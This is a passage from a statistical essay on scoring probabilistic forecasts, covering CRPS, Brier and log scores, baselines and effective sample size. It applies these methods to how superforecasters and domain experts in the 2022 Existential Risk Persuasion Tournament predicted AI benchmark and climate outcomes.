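Analysts can also compute the CRPS from the quantile loss, because it equals twice the average loss over all percentiles from 0 to 100, as *CRPS Learning* (2021) shows. When they have only a few percentiles, they have to approximate this average. *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026) does so from the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. It weights the loss at each percentile by the width of the range that percentile represents, because the percentiles are unevenly spaced and equal weights would overcount the places where they lie close together.

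Another method is to fit a smooth curve through the stated percentiles and score the curve. *Quantile Forecast Matching with a Bayesian Quantile Gaussian Process Model* (2025) tried this on forecasts by 39 teams in a US influenza forecasting competition. The CRPS of the fitted curves correlated at nearly 0.9 with a score calculated directly from the percentiles, so fitting a curve changed fairly little overall.

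The choice of fitted curve can change a single probability much more. The AI experts' forecast for MATH in 2024 had a median of 80% and gave a 5% chance to anything above 95%. If the result was 88%, a bell curve through those two points gives a 19% chance of a result at least that high, while a straight line between them gives 26%. The bell curve also puts more than 1% on scores above 100%, which are impossible.

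A forecast's tail probability is the chance it gave to a result at least as high, or as early, as the actual one. The probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute reports for the AI benchmarks are best read as tail probabilities. They are easy to understand and reveal underestimates well, but they are not proper scores. Someone certain that AI would solve every MATH problem by 2024 would have a tail probability of 100% for an actual result of 88%, despite being wrong.

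### Adding up scores from different questions

Even a forecaster who knows and reports an event's true probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.0475 for one with a 5% chance. Average Brier scores therefore depend heavily on which questions people answered.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips, for an average score of about 0.125. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves the score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster's average of about 0.10 looks clearly better, although predicting rare events perfectly may be the more impressive and useful skill.

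The difficulty of a forecast also depends on when it is made. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) notes that an event can be highly uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before. It compares AI forecasts with market prices at the same moment, because those prices roughly measure how predictable the event was by then.

Errors on questions about quantities can't be added together when their units differ, as with years and dollars per kilogram of hydrogen. Rescaling the errors helps only partly. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests how well AI models forecast events in simulated worlds, put its CRPS values on a common scale, but 82 of its 300 questions about quantities still contributed 58% of the total error. Nane and Cooke found a similar imbalance in 6,761 forecasts by human experts with known answers, where differences between questions accounted for more of the variation than differences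 between experts.

The usual remedy is to standardise, which means comparing each person with everyone else who answered the same question. Karvetski and colleagues, several of whom work at the Forecasting Research Institute, use this formula for data from the IARPA tournaments:

standardised score = (average score on the question − the person's score) / standard deviation

Analysts subtract each person's Brier score from the average score on the question, then divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores were spread. Lower Brier scores are better, so a positive result means the person did better than average. Suppose the average on the 2025 milestone was 0.90 and the standard deviation was 0.06. Forecaster A, with a score of 0.81, would get +1.5, and forecaster B, with 0.96, would get −1.0. Analysts then average these results over all the questions each person answered.

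Dividing by the spread of scores makes questions comparable, but it can inflate trivial differences. If everyone gives between 1% and 3% to an event that does not happen, their Brier scores differ by less than one thousandth. After standardisation, a person who said 3% can still be two standard deviations behind. A set with many near-certain questions would then mostly reward people for being slightly closer to zero.

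ForecastBench's leaderboard adjusts for difficulty without dividing by the spread, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). It estimates how hard each question was from the scores of all the forecasting methods, subtracts that estimate from each score and adds back the average difficulty. This keeps large errors large. Karvetski and colleagues sometimes do the opposite and convert scores into ranks, which removes all information about the size of the errors. If only A and B had answered a question, the ranking would be the same whether B had said 2% or 9%.

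Standardised averages seem to measure something lasting about forecasters. In the IARPA data, Karvetski and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.70 between forecasters' accuracy in one season and the next. Their measure partly rewarded activity as well as skill, because it multiplied each person's average by the share of questions they had answered. The tournament also scored forecasts daily while a question was open, which rewarded quick updating, a skill that the XPT could not measure because its forecasts were fixed.

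### Skipped questions

XPT participants did not all answer the same questions. If the organisers averaged each person's scores over only the questions that person answered, someone could get a good average by avoiding hard ones.

Subtracting each question's average score removes much of this advantage. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses this adjustment so that AI systems neither gain nor lose because of which questions they answered. However, the adjusted score still depends on who else answered. On the XPT's question about computing power, 33 of the 40 people with recorded forecasts were superforecasters, so a standardised score on that question would mostly show how a person, whether expert or superforecaster, compared with superforecasters.

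Analysts can also fill in missing forecasts. In the IARPA data, Karvetski and colleagues gave each person the other participants' median score for the days before that person's first forecast on a question. In ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues require AI models to answer every question and insert a forecast when a model doesn't. They insert 50% for questions from statistical datasets and the crowd's own forecast for questions from prediction markets. They chose the crowd's forecast, which is generous to the model, because teams could otherwise have gained an advantage by copying prices from the markets' websites.

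Average scores based on few answers are unreliable, even when the questions are fair. Someone who answers three questions and averages +1.5 may have been lucky. If there were 38 questions, multiplying that average by the share answered would reduce it to 0.12. This adjustment helps keep people who were lucky on a few questions from topping the ranking, but it also moves poor forecasters who answered few questions toward the middle. Karvetski and colleagues excluded people who answered fewer than ten questions from their main comparisons between individuals.

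### Individuals, group medians and the XPT's measure

The experts' accuracy can mean how well the typical expert did or how well the experts' combined forecast did. The combined forecast usually scores better.

The average of their forecasts is 6% by 2025, 35% by 2030 and 65% by 2035. The squared errors of this combined forecast add up to 1.43, compared with an average of 1.48 for A's and B's separate sums. With squared errors, an average forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, and its advantage grows as the forecasters disagree more. The gain here is small because both forecasters erred in the same direction. If one had given 10% and the other 90%, the combined forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, compared with an individual average of 0.41.

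The median has no such guarantee, but it is less sensitive to a few extreme answers. Simple methods of combining forecasts are often hard to improve on. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) asked an AI model to read several forecasts of the same event, judge their merits and give its own estimate. Its estimates were substantially less accurate than a plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers.

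The best way to combine forecasts depends on what the forecasters know, which can't be determined from the forecasts alone. Satopää and colleagues imagine a basket with one ordinary coin and one that has heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin, flips it and gets heads. Anyone who sees this should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at two in three. If two people report two in three after seeing the same flip, the best combined answer is still two in three. If they saw different flips of the same coin, the best answer rises to four in five, but any average or median of their forecasts would still be two in three.

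A group's combined score depends on how its forecasts are combined and how many members it has, as well as on their skill. The median forecast of 33 superforecasters will usually be steadier than that of two AI experts, even if all 35 people are equally skilled.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 report on the XPT, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers both kinds of score for the 38 questions with known answers. It gives accuracy in standard deviations from the median participant, who scores zero. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a person at +1 did better than about 84% of participants, and a person at +0.2 did better than about 58%. The institute says it compared superforecasters with experts who were answering questions in their own field. The report also scored a sample of educated members of the public and two mechanical forecasts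 on the same scale.

### No change and a continued trend

The mechanical forecasts are baselines that show how well someone could have done without any judgment about the subject. The no-change baseline predicts that a quantity will stay at its latest known value and that a new event will not happen. The trend baseline predicts that a quantity will keep changing at its recent rate.

A forecast of no change is hard to beat on questions where little happens. In the example with 18 milestones, a forecast of 0% for each would have a total Brier score of 1.00. That is almost as good as A's 0.98 and B's 0.97, though its log penalty would be infinite because one milestone was reached. The institute gives a similar reason for the baselines' good results in the XPT, where many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly.

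Baselines like these usually produce a single number, which puts them at a disadvantage on the CRPS. The penalty for a single number is its full distance from the outcome, while a forecaster who gives a range can receive a smaller penalty. Analysts can correct for this by giving the baseline a range based on how far off the same method was in earlier years.

Extending a trend involves more choices, because the analyst has to decide which years count as recent and whether there is a series to extend. Nobody had yearly Olympiad scores for AI in 2022, so a trend forecast of the first gold medal would have needed a substitute, such as results on easier contests.

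For benchmarks, the scale used to measure the trend also matters. Suppose the best score on a test was 40% last year and is 60% now. Adding 20 percentage points a year gives 80% next year, 100% the year after and then 120%, which is impossible.

Log-odds avoid this. The odds of a score p are p/(1 − p), the ratio of right to wrong answers, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A score of 40% means odds of 0.67, and a score of 60% means odds of 1.5, so the odds grew by a factor of 2.25. A straight line in log-odds multiplies the odds by the same factor every year:

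| | Last year | Now | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in percentage points | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 120% |
| Trend in log-odds | 40% | 60% | 77% | 88% | 94% |

Near the ceiling, a log-odds trend rises more slowly than a percentage-point trend, because each step removes a similar share of the remaining errors. At low scores it usually rises faster. If a test score went from 4% to 10% in one year, the percentage-point trend would reach 22% two years later, and the log-odds trend would reach 44%. Models started at about 7% on MATH, so a forecaster who thought in percentage points could easily have expected slow progress when extrapolating in log-odds would have given a rapid rise.

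Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 100%. Satopää and colleagues had this problem with people's forecasts and replaced those values with 0.1% and 99.9%. Errors in a test's answer key may also put the practical ceiling on scores well below 100%, in which case the log-odds trend will overshoot too.

The choice of scale can move a two-year forecast by 10 or 20 percentage points, which can change whether people beat the trend. Analysts should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

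## What the 2022 forecasts scored in 2025

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the 38 XPT questions with known answers. The questions covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

### Accuracy across all 38 questions

The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, which was not a statistically significant difference. If accuracy follows a bell curve with the same spread in each group, a random member of the most accurate group would beat a random member of the least accurate about 55% of the time.

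If two groups of 80 people were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed 0.16 standard deviations about a third of the time. But if one group were truly 0.3 standard deviations better, a standard significance test with groups of this size would miss the difference about half the time. The result therefore rules out a large overall advantage for either group, but not a modest one.

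A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. That gap is ten times the one between the participant groups, so the questions could reveal large differences in accuracy. The cause of the gap is harder to identify, because the participants had either a forecasting record or specialist knowledge and also had four months to discuss the questions in teams.

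Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat either mechanical baseline, no change or a continued trend. This reflects less badly on them than it might seem, because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. If 20 unrelated events each have a 2% chance, there is about a two in three chance that none of them happens. In that case a flat forecast of 0% scores better than a forecast of the true odds, which would score better if one did happen. Three quiet years therefore favored the no-change baseline and are little evidence of how useful it would be as a warning system.

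Combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than being a superforecaster or a domain expert did. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to beat roughly 84% of individuals. But the institute found only weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change baseline, and no evidence that they beat the trend baseline.

Nor can a median correct an error that most of the group shares, and on AI most participants expected too little.

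### The four AI questions

The institute reported the probability that each group had given to four AI results:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts gave every result at least twice the probability that superforecasters did, and almost four times as much for the Olympiad.

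These are almost certainly the probabilities of a result at least this high or this early, because a forecaster who was unsure about future scores would not put 43.5% on one exact value.

A tail probability should be compared with 50%, not 100%. If forecasters are well calibrated, about half of all results fall above their median forecast, so their tail probabilities average 50% over many questions. By this standard, the experts did well on QuALITY, where the result was only slightly above the middle of their range. But their average tail probability of 24.6% suggests that they underestimated progress, and the superforecasters' average of 9.7% suggests a larger underestimate.

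The institute did not say in its summary how it combined individual answers into one percentage for each group, and the method could matter a lot. If five experts gave a result probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%, their median would be 10%, but their mean would be 21.4%, the same as the experts' figure for MATH. If the institute used means, a minority of experts who expected very fast progress could account for much of the gap between the groups. The experts' lead would then be weaker evidence of what a typical AI expert believed in 2022. But the experts led on all four questions, so one odd answer to one question can't explain their lead.

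The size of the experts' error is clearer on MATH, where their median forecast of 80% was less than ten percentage points below the probable result in the high 80s. The best score had climbed from about 7% in 2021 to 50% by July 2022, when Google published results for Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical and scientific text, and the experts expected most of the rise that followed.

On this question, the no-change baseline would have forecast 50%, almost 40 points too low. The trend baseline, if it extended the jump from 7% to 50% as a straight line in log-odds, would have forecast about 98% by mid-2024, around ten points too high. This is a rough calculation from two scores, and the institute may have drawn its trend differently. Even so, the no-change baseline's good result across all 38 questions would have been a poor reason to use it for AI.

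The superforecasters' final forecast for MATH was also far better than their early one. Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that in the first stage of the tournament they gave only a 5% chance to a 2024 score above 55%. They had not anticipated Minerva, which came out at about the time these forecasts were due. By October they gave a 9.3% chance to a result about 30 points higher. The early number is uncertain, since few people recorded forecasts at that stage and some may have run out of time. But the superforecasters would probably have scored much worse on this question if the tournament had closed in July.

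Steinhardt had tried to judge the forecasts in August 2023, before the answers were known. He used the Metaculus crowd's latest forecast as a stand-in for the truth, because it drew on an extra year of news. For each group he took the score that it had given only a 5% chance of being exceeded, and looked up how likely the Metaculus crowd thought a higher result was:

| Benchmark | Chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 5% level | Chance of exceeding the experts' 5% level |
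|---|---|---|
| MATH | 25% | 15% |
| MMLU | 50% | 30% |

Steinhardt concluded that the experts looked better than the superforecasters but might have been overconfident about extreme results. The 2025 figures support the ranking but give less support to the worry about overconfidence, because the experts gave these two results probabilities of 21.4% and 25%, well above 5%. Even the superforecasters gave them 9.3% and 7.2%, which suggests that the results fell just inside the range they had thought plausible. The superforecasters' forecasts were poor, but the Metaculus crowd had seen a substantial risk that they would be worse.

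### The climate questions

On climate technology both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. This time the experts were further off:

| Quantity in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

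The superforecasters' forecast for hydrogen was $3 too low and the experts' was $4 too low. On air capture, the superforecasters' median was 32 times the actual amount and the experts' was 60 times. A forecast of zero would have missed by only 0.01 million tonnes. Simple baselines can do very well on a question like this when an industry builds little in two years.

These figures can't be used to compare how well the groups did on climate and on AI, because the climate figures are distances between a median and the outcome, while the AI figures are probabilities. A forecaster who gave a wide range for the price of hydrogen could miss by $4 and still have given the actual price a reasonable chance, while one who was almost certain could miss by $1 and have given it nearly none.

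Experts on both AI and climate expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts' greater accuracy may therefore be partly due to a general tendency among experts to expect more from technology in their own field, rather than to better knowledge of where AI was heading. However, the AI experts and climate experts were mostly different people, and the organisers had recruited fewer climate experts.

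### How equal overall scores can hide a gap on AI

If all 38 questions count equally, a lead on the four AI questions shrinks to about a tenth of its size in the overall average. The other group can cancel it with a lead about an eighth as large on each of the remaining 34 questions. The superforecasters were closer on both climate questions above, so at least some of this offsetting occurred.

AI may have had more weight than that in the experts' overall score. The institute scored experts on questions in their own field, and about 30 of the 80 experts specialized in AI. If it averaged by person rather than by question, the AI specialists' results would make up more than a third of the average. Experts in other fields would then have had to trail the superforecasters by more for the two groups to have level overall scores.

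The scoring rule can also make the gap on AI look smaller than the percentages suggest. Treat the Olympiad as a simple question of whether AI would reach a gold-level score by 2025:

| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Brier score | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Log penalty | 3.77 | 2.45 |

The experts thought the Olympiad result almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did. Their Brier score is only about 12% better, but their log penalty is 35% lower. The Brier scores are close because the two groups made a similar mistake, and the log penalties differ more because the superforecasters were much more confident in it.

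Short accounts of the results tended to report only half of this. The headline of Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) continued, "They were all wrong." Both groups did underestimate progress on all four AI questions. But a forecast that gave 43.5% to what happened was hardly wrong, and the headline omits that the experts' average probability for the actual outcomes was two and a half times the superforecasters'.

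The article also described the tournament as a promising way to judge disagreements like the one between François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Chollet had come to expect human-level AI sooner, while Patel had grown more doubtful that models would soon learn on the job as people do. The four AI results don't settle that dispute, because a model can score well on a fixed test without learning anything from one day to the next.

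When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the full report on the Effective Altruism Forum, it described "overall performance parity" and said that both groups had underestimated AI progress, but it didn't mention that the superforecasters had underestimated it by more. Someone who read only the announcement could reasonably have concluded that it made no difference which group's AI forecasts they had used.

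## How much a handful of AI questions can prove

The experts gave all four AI results a higher probability than the superforecasters did. This could be strong evidence that experts forecast AI better, or almost none, depending on how independent the four results are and on what the reported percentages measure.

### Odds of 65 to 1, or 2.8 to 1

Suppose the experts' forecasts came from one view of AI progress and the superforecasters' from another. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence, each result multiplies the odds between the two views by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. The experts gave the MATH result a probability of 21.4% and the superforecasters gave it 9.3%, a ratio of 2.3 in the experts' favour. The ratios for MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad are 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7.

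If the four results are independent, the ratios multiply to about 65. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should then be 98% confident in the experts' view.

But the results probably had a common cause. If companies trained larger models on more data and made faster progress in general, scores would have risen on all four tests. A person who had already seen the MATH result would then have found the others much less surprising. In the extreme case, the four results count as only one piece of evidence. A fair ratio for it is the geometric mean of the four ratios, which is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8, and justifies 74% confidence.

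The gap between these answers matters more to someone who starts with a preference. Suppose a reader favored the superforecasters by 4 to 1 because of their record in earlier tournaments. Evidence favoring the experts by 65 to 1 would raise that reader's confidence in the experts' view to 94%. Evidence favoring them by 2.8 to 1 would raise it to only 41%, so the reader would still lean toward the superforecasters.

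### Why the reported percentages overstate the case

The percentages are almost certainly tail probabilities, with the actual result as the threshold. Both calculations instead treat them as forecasts of an event that the organisers had defined beforehand.

Scoring by tail probabilities does not penalise forecasts that are too high. Someone who always predicted the maximum, including an Olympiad gold in the first possible year, would have a tail probability of 100% on all four questions, and would beat the experts by about 500 to 1 under the same multiplication.

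A fair comparison uses the probability that each forecast placed at or very near the actual result. The published figures do not include this, but a rough calculation is possible if both groups' forecasts followed bell curves of equal width:

| Result | Ratio of tail probabilities | Ratio at the result itself |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| MMLU | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| QuALITY | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Olympiad | 3.7 | 2.9 |
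| All four, if independent | 65 | 16 |
| Geometric mean | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Starting from even odds, the experts' view now has a probability of 94% or 67%. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that both groups' curves are equally wide. If the experts' curves were twice as wide as the superforecasters', every ratio in the last column would halve, and the four ratios combined would favor neither group. If the superforecasters' curves were wider, the experts' advantage would grow.

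Better data should exist. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles on the questions about computing costs and spending. The published forecasts for MATH suggest that the benchmark questions had the same format. An analyst with those percentiles could calculate a proper score for each person without the bell curves.

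### What tail probabilities can test

Tail probabilities are still useful for testing whether a forecaster was calibrated. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's tail probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth of them below 0.1. Someone who always predicts the maximum fails this test because all their tail probabilities are 1.

The superforecasters' four values were all at or below 0.201. For a calibrated forecaster, the chance of this is 0.201⁴, or 0.0016, if the questions are independent, and 0.201 if the four move together completely, because they then amount to one draw. The experts' values were all at or below 0.435, which has a chance of 0.036 if the questions are independent and 0.435 if they move together completely.

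This calculation uses only the largest of the four values and ignores how low the others were. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining such values, uses all of them. If the questions are independent, the combined value is 0.008 for the superforecasters and 0.13 for the experts. In that case, the superforecasters' forecasts look too low, while the experts may have been calibrated but unlucky. If the outcomes share one cause, the evidence against either group is weak.

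### The effective number of questions

Most sets of questions lie somewhere between complete independence and complete dependence. Statisticians describe such a set by its effective number of questions, the number of independent questions that would average out luck equally well:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between them. When comparing two groups, r should be the average correlation, across questions, of the differences between the groups' scores. It is high if the group that wins on one question usually wins on the others too.

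| Average correlation | 4 questions | 40 questions | Unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 40 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

As the number of questions grows, the effective number of independent questions approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between questions. At a correlation of 0.6, a thousand more benchmark questions from the same years would add less information than one independent question.

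Nobody can estimate r reliably from four results. It is probably high for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, because the same general-purpose language models improved on all three. The Olympiad result came about a year later and required long chains of reasoning, so it may be partly independent of the others. If r was 0.6, the four questions count as 1.4 independent ones, and the odds in favor of the experts are roughly 4.4 to 1 using the reported percentages, or 2.7 to 1 using the bell-curve ratios. Starting from even odds, the lower figure gives 73% confidence in the experts.

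Even a low correlation between questions can greatly weaken the evidence from a large set of them. Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, looked at 41 questions on whether some AI development would happen by a given date. The crowd's forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. Given those forecasts, the chance of 11 or fewer was 2.5% if the questions were independent. Dillon warned that this figure was too low because progress in AI affects many questions at once. With an average correlation of 0.1, the 41 questions would provide only as much evidence as eight independent ones, and the chance would rise to nearly 18%.

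### How many questions a fair contest needs

The number of questions also limits how small a difference in skill a contest can reveal. Suppose one group is better by d standard deviations per question, where the standard deviation measures how much the gap between the two groups varies from one question to the next. A test with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm will detect the difference 80% of the time if the number of independent questions is at least

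n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, or power. At that power, detecting a difference of 0.2 takes 196 questions. With 38 independent questions, the difference would have to be about 0.45, and with four, 1.4. Four questions would detect a difference of 0.2 only about 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false alarm rate.

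The significance test in the 2025 results accounted for chance in who took part, but not for chance in which questions the organisers asked or how they turned out. Recruiting more participants reduces only the first kind of chance.

*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, by a Metaculus employee, reports a simulation with similar results. The simulation generated events with known probabilities and compared a perfect forecaster, who always stated the true probability, with others whose forecasts contained random errors. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one in about 24% of contests with 50 independent questions. Even with 100 questions, a standard statistical test detected a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time.

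One reader replied that a difference too small to notice after 100 questions may not matter. The author answered that a consistent error of about ten percentage points does matter, and that a contest can easily miss it. Suppose each event has a 45% chance and one forecaster always says 55%. Another reader calculated that, over 51 such events, this forecaster would still have about a 24% chance of looking more accurate than someone who correctly says 45%.

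Differences in accuracy between competent forecasting methods are often small. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study, co-authored by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. The post argues that these percentages understate the gain. In sports, moving from the model to the market improved accuracy half as much as adding the two teams' records to a model based only on which team was at home. A useful difference between superforecasters and experts could therefore easily be too small to detect with four questions, or even 38.

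### Questions that close only when something happens

The Olympiad question has an additional problem because it asked for the year an AI would reach gold. The three benchmark questions had a fixed date in 2024, so the organisers could score them whether progress was fast or slow. They could score the Olympiad question in 2025 only because an AI had already reached gold. Otherwise, it would not have been among the 38.

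Scoring only the milestones that have happened favors people who expect events early. If ten milestones each have a true 10% chance of happening by 2025, on average one will happen. One forecaster correctly gives each a 10% chance, and another gives each 50%. If the organisers score only the milestone that happened, the accurate forecaster's log penalty is 2.30 and the other's is 0.69. If they score all ten, the penalties are 3.25 and 6.93, so the accurate forecaster wins.

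Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. When the analysis included events that had already happened but left out those still pending, the forecaster's probabilities seemed too low. The error disappeared once every deadline had passed.

Lehmann found the same effect in real forecasts from Metaculus. Of 2,018 settled questions, 35 had deadlines after the date he collected the data. Including them made events seem 1.47 percentage points more frequent relative to the forecasts. That shift is small, but fewer than 2% of the questions caused it, whereas one in four questions in the XPT's AI results has this problem.

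In Dillon's data, seven of 41 Metaculus questions asking when an AI milestone would arrive had closed, six of them earlier than the crowd had predicted. Dillon checked how many of all 41 the crowd had expected to close by then, because the seven alone would suggest that it had badly underestimated AI. The crowd had given 11 questions at least a 25% chance of closing, and those forecasts together implied that about seven would close, but only four of them did. For these 11 questions, the crowd had if anything expected progress too soon, although Dillon thought one more perhaps should have closed.

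Lehmann proposes leaving out any question whose deadline has not passed. Similarly, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends using only questions for which every possible resolution can already be checked. Leaving out the Olympiad question reduces the experts' advantage from 65:1 to 17:1 if the three remaining questions are independent, or from 2.8:1 to 2.6:1 if they share one cause. Closing questions early therefore exaggerates the experts' lead, but they would still be ahead without it.

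The organisers could instead keep the Olympiad question and score every date question as of the end of 2025. That would include the XPT's question about when a single AI system would pass a set of four tests, including a two-hour Turing test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the superforecasters' median answer was 2060 and the experts' was 2045. The question was still open when the institute published its results in 2025. Forecasters who expected a long wait deserve a little credit for each year that passes without such a system, but they get none while the question remains unscored.

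*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that when events are hard to predict, even the best available forecasts will look bad if people examine only the extreme outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who know others will judge them this way have a reason to exaggerate, because they look wise if the dramatic event happens and nobody checks if it doesn't. Both works recommend grouping forecasts by the probability given instead of by the outcome. For AI, this means collecting every development that a group gave about a 5% chance and counting how many happened.

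The four published AI results may also be a selection from a larger set. The institute says that the 38 questions included "other AI progress indicators", but its summary gives the two groups' probabilities for only these four. The superforecasters also seem to have guessed too low on at least one other AI question. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, while Astral Codex Ten cites a leak that put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million. That supports the finding that superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but it does not show whether the experts were closer.

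### One period and a small group of experts

All the forecasts date from 2022 and the four results came in 2024 and 2025, so they test both groups in a single period, when AI progress happened to be fast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* uses a presidential election to show how one hidden factor can decide a whole forecasting contest. Many questions about 2025 depended on who won in 2024. A forecaster who assumed one winner had about an even chance of beating someone who had weighed both possibilities sensibly.

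The hidden factor in the AI questions was whether larger models would keep improving as they had before 2022. A group that always expects fast progress will win most questions in a fast period and lose most in a slow one. If fast and slow periods were equally likely, such a group would win five periods in a row by luck once in 32 tries, so even an unbroken run of clear wins would take many years to become convincing.

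The 2030 answers will add less evidence than their number suggests, because they will test the same 2022 forecasts over a longer period. A new test would need new forecasts as well. The groups may also disagree little about the three benchmarks in 2030. According to the organisers' 2023 report, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, there was "little or no separation" between their forecasts for that year. Perhaps both groups expected scores near the maximum by then, but this similarity also weakens the idea that the experts had a very different view of where these benchmarks were heading.

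The forecasts on AGI differ more. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. The organisers fixed this event in advance, so ordinary likelihood ratios apply. If Bostrom does affirm it, the odds shift by a factor of 9 toward the experts. If he doesn't, they shift by a factor of only 1.09 toward the superforecasters, which would be very little evidence about which group had the better view of AGI.

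The comparison also included few experts. If about 30 AI experts were a random sample of their field, there would be a 96% chance that the field's true median lay between their 10th- and 21st-lowest answers. With five experts, the chance that it lay between the lowest and highest answers would be 94%, and with two it would be 50%. The institute's summary does not give the number of experts who answered each of the four AI questions.

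The experts were also not a random sample. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was worried about AI, wrote afterwards that he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning", according to Astral Codex Ten. He saw only a small fraction of the participants, so this is weak evidence about the whole group. If he was right, we can learn little from the XPT about how well the people who build AI systems can forecast their progress.

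The experts also disagreed widely among themselves. The median probability they gave for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% across all 30, but Hadshar reports a median of 3% for the five who had best predicted other participants' answers. Those five were not a random selection either, but with views this far apart, recruiting somewhat different experts could have changed the group's median substantially.

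### A better test

A better comparison would need new forecasts at regular intervals. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. This would test each group over several periods and let forecasters respond to news, which the XPT's participants could not do after October 2022.

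The choice of questions matters more than their number. Suppose the organisers ran six independent half-yearly rounds of 40 questions each. With an average correlation of 0.1 between questions in the same round, the 240 questions would be worth about 49 independent ones, enough to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations with 80% power. With a correlation of 0.6, they would be worth about ten, enough to detect only differences of 0.9 or more. In practice, fast progress often continues from one round to the next, so these figures are optimistic.

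Organisers can lower the correlation by asking about things with different causes, such as company revenue, electricity supply, robotics and new laws. They can also ask which of two benchmarks will rise more, since general progress lifts both. But a test with only such questions would leave out how fast AI as a whole will advance, which is what most people want to know. The test still needs some questions about overall progress, and analysts should count those as only a few independent questions.

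The organisers could avoid favouring surprising topics by writing a large bank of questions and drawing from it at random. Karger and colleagues do this in ForecastBench, drawing 1,000 questions at a time. Every question should have a fixed deadline. For milestones, participants can give a probability for each year, so that the organisers can score every milestone at any date, even if it has not happened.

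Superforecasters and domain experts should all answer every question, and the organisers should record everyone's first forecast before the two groups talk to each other. The organisers should also publish the scoring rule and the trend baseline before the first round. If one group is larger, analysts can repeatedly draw equal numbers of forecasters from each and compare the medians, which removes the larger group's advantage from averaging.

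Even if one group clearly won, the result wouldn't show why, because superforecasters and experts differ in both subject knowledge and forecasting record. Adding a third group of AI researchers who had done well in earlier forecasting tournaments would help separate the two. If they beat the other researchers, that would show that forecasting skill helps predict AI progress, and if they beat the superforecasters, that would show that knowledge of the field helps too.

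## Other tests of AI forecasts, from 2016 to 2026

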